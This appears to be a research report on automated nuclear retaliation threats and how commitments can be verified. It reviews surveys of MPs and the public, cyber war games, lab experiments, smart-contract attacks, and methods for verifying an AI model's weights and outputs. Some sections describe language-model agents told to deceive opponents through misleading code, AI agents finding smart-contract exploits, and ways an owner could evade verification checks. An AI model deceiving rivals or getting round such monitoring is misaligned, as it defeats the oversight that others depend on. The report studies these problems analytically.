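Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. They also said whether Britain should join its allies in crossing it.

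In September 2023, 800 members of the public read the ambiguous warning, and then each read one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought crossing the line would probably bring a nuclear attack. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the human-controlled one. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Automation also raised by over 13 points the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. It made no significant difference to how threatening people found Russia or to their views on military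 spending and nuclear disarmament.

In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. These were their average answers:

| | Ambiguous | Human-controlled | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Reluctance to cross it, on a seven-point scale** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
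| **Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it** | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though automation barely changed their estimates of nuclear use. Their fear of accidents rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Why MPs backed away from a threat they found no more credible

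Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred the limited harm of backing down to a gamble on nuclear war. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God if disbelief carries even a small chance of eternal punishment. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

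The attacker in this report's running example would not react to that kind of uncertainty. It values an attack at 10 − 60*p*, where *p* is the chance of a strike. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent, the attack is worth −13.4, the same as if it were sure that *p* was 39 per cent. So the uncertainty explanation works only if MPs disliked not knowing the odds or focused on the worst case.

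The accident estimates make the MPs' reaction more puzzling. A threat should restrain a calculating rival only to the extent that crossing the line increases the danger. By the MPs' estimates, crossing it added 12.2 points to the risk under human control and 10.9 points under automation. In the running example, if the attacker loses 50 from a strike whether or not it has attacked, attacking and waiting are each worth about −13 under human control. Under automation, attacking is worth −13.5 and waiting −14.1, so attacking is slightly better.

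Automation also raised the public's estimates of the danger of crossing the line and of staying behind it by about the same amount. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down. That would make sense if people expected Russia to switch the system off once the crisis ended. If they expected it to stay on, backing down would leave them exposed to the same accident, which is the assurance problem Schelling described.

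### A threat that arrives already verified

Everyone who read an explicit threat also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it. In the automated version, the agencies confirmed both that Putin had issued the order and that the launch system "has been turned on". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study, that they wanted to compare strong forms of the two threats, and they leave the effect of doubt to future research. The surveys therefore measure how people respond once a source they trust has told them that the system exists and is running, and do not test verification itself.

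If people weighted the automated and human-controlled versions of the threat by how likely they thought each was, a 50 per cent belief in the machine would halve the 12.3-point effect to about 6 points. The rival in the opening section, who gave even odds on each of the three verification questions, would see only a 12.5 per cent chance of a working machine with no off switch, which would reduce the effect to about 1.5 points. The effect could even become negative if suspecting a bluff about the machine led people to doubt the rest of the threat.

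In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed about 1,060 more members of the public. They removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, reasoning that a real system might well have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat significantly more credible than the human-controlled one, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the possibility of an override matters, because the two public surveys used different people at different times. A direct test would have randomly assigned those sentences within one survey. The MPs, who also read the version without them, did become more reluctant to cross the line.

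Schwartz and Horowitz write that a government could make a claim of automation more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly and risking its reputation if the claim proved false, or telling the rival in private. A demonstration could show that a computer can launch a missile, but the owner might disconnect it afterwards. Statements put the owner's reputation at stake, but this binds the owner less than the machine itself would, so a rival who doubts that the owner would give up control has reason to doubt the statement too.

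Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that their results raise the question of how a state would convince others that it had automated its threats. They think states would be very unlikely to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, states have a reason to pretend they have automated. Rivals might still find the claim plausible if the state was losing a war, or if its leader was an autocrat who did not trust the army. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude, of 9 to 13 percentage points, "meaningful but modest", and they measured those changes in an experiment that already supplied the verification.

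### War games with a way into the rival's command system

The surveys did not cover what a rival does once it has found a weakness. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this in war games with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took control of a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

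The organisers randomly assigned teams to one of four conditions. Some teams had secret cyber access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably block its ability to launch, though nobody knew for how long. Others learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their system. A third group had both the access and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

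| | Access only | Access and weakness | Weakness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used the access, first crisis** | 45% | about half as many | – | – |
| **Used the access, second crisis** | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| **Nuclear attack, first crisis** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Nuclear attack, second crisis** | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Only teams with access to the other side's system launched a nuclear attack, but there were few such cases. Nuclear use occurred in 9 per cent of games in the second crisis, or about ten teams at most. It is much better established that teams used the access itself. Over 30 per cent of the teams without access in the second crisis still included a cyber attack on the neighbour's command system in their plans.

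Players often regarded the access as a covert and less escalatory option, but many combined it with other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyber attack on the command system. The cards describing the access and the weakness expressed uncertainty about the effects in nearly identical language, but Schneider and colleagues found that players tended to trust their own access and sometimes played down the weakness in their own system.

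These results are discouraging for an owner deciding how much of a retaliation machine to show. They suggest that if an inspection revealed something like the nine-in-ten trick, the rival would probably use it in a serious crisis. Fear of the same treatment did little to prevent this. It seemed to hold back some vulnerable teams in the first crisis, but vulnerable teams used their access even more often in the second crisis.

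Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system became more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Among those with a weakness and no access, about 60 per cent of players in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had restrained their use of nuclear weapons. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". A rival that reveals its access may therefore benefit from the owner's loss of confidence, even though the owner can then look for the flaw.

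Many vulnerable teams responded by planning to delegate launch authority to lower commanders or to a machine, and some wanted to tell the neighbour. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would separate part of its arsenal from the command network, authorise local commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the network, and inform the other side.

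In the running example, the trick works nine times in ten, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a strike, and deterrence needs just over 16.7 per cent. Such a plan would make up the difference if separate commanders retaliated only about 7.4 per cent of the time after the trick had succeeded. But it would also make an attack on a computer network a cause of nuclear war. If a neighbour did not believe the announcement and used its access as readily as the players did, it would start the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

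The games can't show how often a neighbour would believe it, because the teams had no live opponent and nobody worked out the results of their moves. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the access more powerful than it would probably be in reality. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* stresses that a network's structure determines whether an attack on it is feasible and effective. An owner with several independent links would have less to fear from a single discovered flaw than the teams did.

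### Noisy commitment in the laboratory

Players in the surveys and war games had little reason to question the information they received. Laboratory economists have tested what happens when the information is sometimes wrong. In theory, even slight noise can destroy the value of a commitment, as Bagwell showed, although a mixed equilibrium preserves most of it. Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play a similar game for money in 1998.

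A leader chose S, the committed move, or C, the move that pays best if the follower ignores the leader's choice. The payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first, were:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

In the noisy versions, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower had to reply before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles but met a different opponent in every round.

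Bagwell's equilibrium in pure strategies predicts that no leader will play S in the noisy versions. The actual numbers were:

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Mixed-equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | – |
| **1%** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 99% |
| **10%, five rounds** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 90% |
| **10%, ten rounds** | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 90% |

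Noise of 10 per cent did discourage inexperienced leaders, which gives Bagwell's prediction some support in the first round. With practice, most leaders learned to commit. (Without noise, every leader should have played S. Huck and Müller suspected that some switched to C because they were bored.)

The leaders were responding to followers who mostly believed the reports. In the noisy games, followers played C only 7.5 per cent of the time after a report of S, slightly less often than when reports were always true. If followers believe every report and 10 per cent of reports are wrong, a leader earns an average of 0.9 × 4.80 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C, so committing is clearly worthwhile.

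Followers also believed reports of C more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. With 10 per cent noise, followers in that equilibrium would have dismissed such a report and played S about 38 per cent of the time, but over all rounds they did so only about 12 per cent of the time. Huck and Müller could not statistically rule out the mixed equilibrium in the final rounds, partly because those rounds had so few reports of C.

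This trust was sensible because followers had no grounds for the certainty about leaders' moves that Bagwell's argument requires. With these payoffs, a follower should believe a report of C whenever leaders play C more often than reports are wrong. At 1 per cent noise, leaders played C 17 per cent of the time over the five rounds, so a report of C was far more likely to be true than false. Because leaders varied their moves, followers had a reason to pay attention to the reports, which made commitment worthwhile for leaders.

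*The Fragility of Commitment* similarly shows in theory that, when followers must pay to observe, commitment regains its value under quantal-response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but are less likely to make those that reduce their payoffs more. A rival who thinks governments sometimes lie, blunder or fail to maintain their equipment likewise has a reason to inspect.

People may believe a commitment and still refuse to give in to it. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) had pairs of players act as competing firms, in which the follower either saw the leader's output exactly or didn't see it at all. As theory predicts, leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see their move. But followers who saw a leader taking advantage tended to produce slightly more than was best for themselves, apparently to punish what they considered unfair.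 Leaders responded by producing less than the theory predicts. An automated threat that forces a rival into a humiliating bargain may meet the same resistance, though resisting cost the followers in these experiments only small sums of money, while a rival might be risking a war.

### From players to governments

The surveys and war games assigned people to conditions at random, so they are good at showing which way a piece of information pushes a decision. They are much worse at predicting how often governments would act in a given way. The MPs' estimate of a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use summarises their opinions about a hypothetical Putin, and most of these MPs are not nuclear experts. Respondents who favoured crossing the red line also did not have to live with the consequences.

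Findings about the public apply to politicians to some extent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, in which the public and elites responded in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were a partial exception, since automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to them. Public opinion can also influence leaders directly. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American officials, offers evidence that public opinion can both enable and constrain elite preferences on nuclear use.

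War games come closer to a real cabinet than surveys of individuals do, because players have to argue with one another. In one game, a head of state who pushed for a nuclear attack was, in a player's words, "overruled and impeached". A survey would have recorded that person's preference and missed the group's decision. But a three-hour game can't reproduce months of mobilisation, or leaders who know their own families might die.

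The experiments also gave people unusually trustworthy information. In Berlin, the players drew the chips themselves and knew exactly how often a report would be wrong. The MPs had assurances from two countries' intelligence agencies, and the war game teams had a card describing what their cyber access could do. The committed side could not forge the evidence in any of these cases. The owner of a real system could stage a demonstration or hide an override, and its rival would not know the error rate.

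## AI agents and smart contracts whose code opponents can read

AI agents that compete by submitting programs can read their opponent's policy, whereas the MPs and war gamers had to take somebody's word for what the other side had built. Researchers have recently begun testing how language models use that ability. People have published automated commitments on blockchains for about a decade, with real money at stake.

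### Language models that write programs against each other

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. The researchers asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

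Earlier programs could do little with an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other in two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, two players move around a grid picking up coloured coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour, so the cooperative policy is to leave the opponent's coins alone. Each match had ten stages, and each side wrote a new program for every stage. An agent could study its opponent's program from the previous stage, and its own program received the opponent's current code when it ran.

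The agents had one of three aims: to score as highly as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. The third group tried to exploit opponents most often, and only these agents made much use of code designed to mislead. It gained them little. They and the plain score-maximisers took some advantage of the cooperative agents, but only a moderate amount, and the deceivers did not substantially outscore their opponents. (Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies, so the counts of deception depend on its judgement. The main results are these classifications and the scores, not a rate of cooperation.)

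The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers always won out.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. GPT-4o judged only 9.9 per cent of later strategies to be independent of the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still responding to each other, but they mostly adapted between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules like tit for tat. Because the code was open in every match, these results can't show how much of the cooperation came from openness.

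The experimenters' software gave each program the code its opponent was actually running, so the agents did not need to verify it. The program an agent studied between stages was less reliable evidence, because the opponent could replace it before the next stage. An agent could submit peaceful programs for nine stages and an attacking one in the tenth. A program that read its opponent's current code could detect the change, but the agents had largely stopped writing programs that read it.

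Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read the other player's code, write code in response, and improve it using the scores and any error messages. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the pair quickly found the best outcome. When two agents had to gather food together on a grid, their results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. Lin and colleagues assume that the code each agent receives is genuine. They justify this for cooperative tasks by arguing that nobody gains by deceiving, but that reasoning doesn't apply to rivals, who may gain by deceiving each other.

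### Strategies written in English

Glass replaced the programs with short English documents that every player can read. In each round, one player either splits 60 units equally with another or keeps them all. A language model acts as the judge, reading both players' documents and working out what the first player's strategy requires. Glass tested nine strategies in every pairing, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

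Players in this game value extra money less the more they have. Sharing lowers the giver's satisfaction by 0.68 on the game's scale and raises the recipient's by 3.43, so a strategy still gains from sharing with five others if that leads one more to share with it. The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly those players who would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, because four of the nine strategies took everything from it. Always taking scored 40.4, because only the player who shared with everyone shared with it.

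In this game, the document a player shows is the policy that runs. The judge decides from the published text, and the owner cannot act differently later. However, the players have to trust the judge. When two copies of Mirror meet, their documents are consistent with both sharing and taking, and the judge chose sharing. Two newer models agreed with the original judge in 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, but rivals would still have to agree on whose model to use for the doubtful ones.

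Much of the cooperation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also depended on outside enforcement. Its six models always defected in one-off social dilemmas. The additions that most reduced defection were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does, and mediators, which act for any player that delegates to them. The players knew the mediator's full plan in advance, and the experimental software carried it out.

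### What a rival can learn without the code

Keeping the code secret offers only partial protection if a rival can watch the policy in use. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that other language models had written for five games, including poker and a tank battle. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 games, could write up to five opponents designed to draw out particular responses, and then submitted its own version of the hidden program. Starting from a simple default program, the models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between its moves and the hidden program's. Most of this improvement came from watching, and the designed opponents mainly helped the stronger models.

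Rahmani and colleagues then had five models write programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs. All five won least often when they knew only the rules, more often when they had a reconstruction, and most often when they had the true code. The strongest, GPT-5, soon learned to win without a reconstruction or the true code, while weaker models kept benefiting from them. The test makes reconstructions look more useful than they typically would be, because the researchers picked the 20 programs that the models had recovered most accurately. It may understate the value of the true code, because the instructions discouraged attacks that depended on its exact details.

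The hidden programs did not adapt or conceal anything. A retaliation machine would be harder to reconstruct because a rival may never see it activate.

Models don't always make good use of code they can see. In the *CodeClash* (2025) tournament, when opponents' code was open, GPT-5 looked at it in 12.8 per cent of rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 99.3 per cent, but reading more brought no clear advantage. In *CATArena* (2025), a Claude agent in a poker tournament read the code of the leading players, found that they bet aggressively, and rewrote its own program to estimate how aggressive each opponent was.

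### Smart contracts as visible commitments

Each smart contract has its own address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and can hold money. Two investors who each fear paying alone can lock their deposits in a contract that spends the money only if both have paid. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) point out in *Game theory on the blockchain* that anyone can inspect a contract at any time. According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), nobody can change a contract once its owner has deployed it, so the commitment is as strong as the network's cryptography.

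Smart contracts are most convincing as evidence that the policy shown is the one running. The computers that maintain the ledger all run the code stored at the contract's address, so an owner can't display one program and run another. The contract also holds the money it is programmed to pay out, whereas a cryptographic proof about a launch policy can't show that anyone has connected the policy to a launcher.

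The owner can sometimes change the policy, but a reader can usually find out whether this is possible. Many developers hold the money in a contract that forwards every request to a second contract, which an administrator can replace. The reader can see this arrangement in the code but still has to find out who controls the replacement.

A smart contract's code determines what will happen, but it is weaker evidence that the policy matches its owner's description, because the owner, the users and any paid reviewers may all have misunderstood the code.

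### Losses from code that anyone could read

In 2016 the DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in Ethereum's currency, ether. In June an attacker found that the contract paid out money before updating its records, and used the flaw to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The contract ran exactly as written, but its investors had not realized that the code allowed this. No single owner could revoke the contract's commitment, but the people running the network could override it. The next month, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which the investors could recover it.

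In November 2017 a user took control of code shared by hundreds of wallets from the company Parity and destroyed it, apparently by accident. This froze more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Ethereum's users did not agree to rewrite the ledger a second time, and the owners could not repair their wallets because they had no way to change the code.

AI agents have since made it much cheaper to search for flaws. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, published in December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. In simulated copies of the blockchains, the models together found successful attacks on just over half of the contracts. Three of the models could have taken the $4.6 million in the title from contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended.

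The researchers also had two of the models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. At that price, a one in a thousand chance of taking $10,000 is worth about eight times the cost of examining a contract, so an owner can no longer assume that a small or obscure contract will escape attention.

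### Extracting more by committing first

A contract can also harm others while working exactly as its owner intended. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a small game in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* Player B has a coin and can hand it to player A or keep it. If B keeps it, A can destroy them both. The paper makes destruction infinitely bad, but a loss of 100 is enough:

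| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **B hands over the coin** | 1 | 0 |
| **B keeps it and A does nothing** | 0 | 1 |
| **B keeps it and A destroys both** | −100 | −100 |

Without contracts, B keeps the coin, because A would not destroy itself over it. But if A first deploys a contract that destroys both players unless A receives the coin, B does better by handing it over. A gains 1 and never has to carry out the threat. B should give in even if it is fairly sure the contract won't work. If *p* is the chance that the contract works, keeping the coin is worth 1 − 101*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/101.

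If B deployed first, it could protect itself with a contract that keeps the coin whatever happens, and A would gain nothing from its threat. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. Public contracts can therefore set off the kind of commitment race that Kokotajlo described.

The danger depends on the rules of the game. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In one, both sides pay a deposit, and a buyer who wrongly disputes a delivery loses theirs. Suppose the goods are worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 1. A normal sale leaves the buyer 4 better off. The seller can instead deploy a contract that withholds the goods unless the buyer commits to disputing a genuine delivery. A buyer who complies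 loses the deposit and ends up 3 better off, which still beats the 0 from no sale. The seller neither gains nor loses from this, so the attack requires a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no benefit. The other escrow contract sends disputes to an outside judge. With suitable deposits and a judge who is wrong less than half the time, no such threat changes the outcome.

Competition between sellers can break down in a similar way. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) imagine vendors selling popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. The vendors stand for the operators who add transactions to a blockchain, and the customer stands for someone exchanging currencies there. A popsicle is worth 1 to the customer at the first stall and loses a tenth of its value with each stall they pass. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 0.1, because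 the customer could walk on to a second vendor who would sell for nothing. With contracts, the first vendor can commit to undercutting any rival that refuses to charge an even higher price. The others comply, so the first vendor can charge almost the full 1.

Landis and Schwartzbach thought nobody could carry out this attack at the time, partly because most blockchains allow contracts only a limited set of instructions. Related work is also theoretical. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), the first user to commit gets a transaction processed free, while the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes attacks on the payments that keep Ethereum running, and finds that none of the changes then under discussion would prevent them. These attacks assume the attacker commits first. *Stackelberg Attack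 on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) shows how the investors who supply an exchange with currency could use a contract against those who set its fees.

Players may also be unable to work out what a set of public contracts implies. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two contracts in games where everyone sees every move. They prove that with an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method.

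### How far contracts resemble military or AI policies

A rival who has a contract's code can copy it and try thousands of attacks in private, as the AI agents did. A rival could do the same with a retaliation machine if its owner published the code. In both cases, an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw that the owner missed. Flaws are also difficult to repair, because the code was made permanent so that rivals would believe the commitment.

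Anyone in the world who finds a flaw in a smart contract can profit from it immediately, and the theft appears on a public ledger where other developers can learn from it. If a contract has held a large sum for years without a theft, that is therefore strong evidence that it is sound. A long period without an attack would be much weaker evidence for a nuclear command system, because few people could profit from a flaw in one, and a government that found a flaw would probably keep quiet until a crisis.

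A contract also needs reliable information about the world outside the ledger. The defender in the earlier example could commit to responding without revealing anything about its sensors or launchers. It would lock 50 in a contract that gives the money away if the defender is attacked and doesn't respond. But someone has to report to the contract whether an attack and a response took place, and either side could try to deceive or bribe that person. Losing the deposit also might not matter to a government whose cities had just been bombed.

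AI policies raise a further difficulty because contracts consist of code that people can read, while a neural network's policy is spread over millions or billions of numbers. Lin and colleagues had a language model write programs partly because other agents can't interpret those numbers. An AI agent could put such a program in a contract, and its rival could verify every line. The rival would still know little about the model that wrote the program, or about what that model would do in situations the contract didn't cover.

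## Proposals for verifying how an AI model will behave

A rival can work out what a smart contract will do by reading its code, but reading a neural network's weights, the numbers that make it up, reveals almost nothing about how it will act. Suppose a state puts an AI system in charge of some of its missiles and promises that the system will never start a war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses almost the same promise, that a model "will not execute military first-strikes". It rates the feasibility of such agreements as medium and estimates that the verification methods will take "1–100? years" to develop.

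A rival who doubts the promise may build more weapons or strike first. To believe it, the rival has to confirm four links:

1. The weights are the ones the owner declared.
2. Those weights are running in the system that controls the missiles.
3. The system's outputs came from those weights.
4. The weights will keep the promise in situations nobody has tested.

The owner's power to change its mind threatens every link, because loading different weights may take only minutes.

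### Fingerprints of the weights

An owner can publish a hash to identify a model without revealing its weights. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the whole file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same one.

A rival can compare hashes taken at different times to check whether a model has changed, though a single hash doesn't reveal what the model does. In the procedure that Scher and Thiergart describe, secure hardware hashes the weights and the code that runs them while inspectors test the model, then signs the result. Similar hardware does the same when the owner deploys the model. If the two hashes match, the deployed model is the one the inspectors tested. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one to four years to make ready. They considered the problem solved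 in principle but weren't sure that existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

Even a harmless correction changes a model's hash, so the corrected model no longer matches the tested one. Developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it. They then have to repeat the tests or keep a secure record of every change, which might show that the new model differs only slightly from the tested one.

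The rival may also want evidence that the owner trained the model to refuse first strikes. Inspectors could repeat part of the training and check that it produces weights with the right hash. The owner could also supply cryptographic proofs of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that each proof about training on samples of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights.

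Such proofs can cover only a small part of a large training run. According to figures that Scher and Thiergart use, the largest Llama 3.1 model processed about 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds. Proving that many tokens one sample at a time, at 130.6 seconds per sample, would take about 47 days.

### Secure hardware and who has to trust it

The second link needs evidence from the machine itself. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Hardware of this kind can provide attestation, a signed statement about what it is running:

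1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip.
2. The rival sends a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip hashes the code and weights in its protected area, then signs the hash together with the random number.
4. The rival checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the tests.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimated that attested model execution was two to three years from ready. NVIDIA already sells the underlying technology, but none of the four large providers Ansari studied offered it through their model services. Ansari attributed this to the providers' product decisions rather than a lack of technology.

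That estimate assumes a fairly cooperative owner. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, as the owner does here. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA's protection is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. An owner who extracted the private key could sign a false statement that looked genuine. The rival also has to trust the manufacturer, which may be a company in the owner's country.

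*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would monitor how the owner uses the chip from inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. Anyone could examine the design. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five.

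Rival blocs that can't agree on a manufacturer could each supply a processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through both processors and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. This would add to the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think even a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price would be tolerable.

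Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would catch at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, but if only ten were, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Training a forbidden model would take many compromised chips, but a launch system might run on a handful.

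Besides reporting what a chip is doing, a guarantee processor could prevent it from running any weights except the approved ones. This would make the promise a real commitment, because the owner could no longer load a different model at will. However, the owner might replace the whole device with an unrestricted one when war began, much as a leader could switch on Perimeter's automatic mode after the inspectors had left. Aarne and Petrie list replacement as an open problem for drones and other military systems. They also ask how a foreign inspector could confirm that the device is properly built in without learning too much about the weapon.

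### Re-running logged samples

For the third link, a rival can check past outputs by running the model again. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that records the traffic of an entire data centre for this purpose:

1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hash the data that passes through.
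2. The rival receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The rival later picks some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility runs the model on the recorded inputs and checks that it gives the recorded outputs.

Passive splitters divide the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the owner can see everything the rival receives. The device also rewrites details such as message timing, which the owner could otherwise use to smuggle out data. The design doesn't require both sides to trust any single processor. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus modest materials. Their design covers only the recording, so other methods would have to handle the re-running and make sure that no secret cable or transmitter bypassed the taps.

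If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give the rival a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. This works well for a rule about how a company uses its chips month after month, but a first strike needs only one order. If the owner hid a single false record among a million, 3,200 checks would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time, and even a successful check would come after the missiles had been launched.

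Another difficulty with re-running is that the same model can give a different output for the same input, because computers can round their calculations differently depending on the hardware and how many requests they process together. If rounding changes one token, everything after it changes too. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied which variations occur without tampering, so that a checker can flag the rest. They tested their method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights and found that it could provide strong protection at little extra cost. They wanted to detect thieves hiding stolen weights inside ordinary answers, but the same checks can reveal a substituted model.

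A checker can verify a calculation without repeating all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the provider records the values that pass between blocks of the network's layers, along with their hashes. The client picks a block, recomputes it inside secure hardware and compares the results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a method in which two servers run the same model and at least one is assumed to be honest. If their answers differ, a referee can find out which is right in a small number of steps, even for a very large model. Rivals could each nominate a server, but both servers would then hold the model's weights.

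### Proving each output

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from the committed weights while keeping the weights hidden. Ansari estimated in September 2026 that such proofs needed another five to ten years of research because they required far too much computation for commercial use. Two working systems for large models appeared within about two months. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and mentioned checking compliance with agreed limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Anthropic has released the code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other system and compares the two.

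| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 32 billion weights |
| **Proving time, compared with running the model** | 71–93 times as long | 41–50 times as long |
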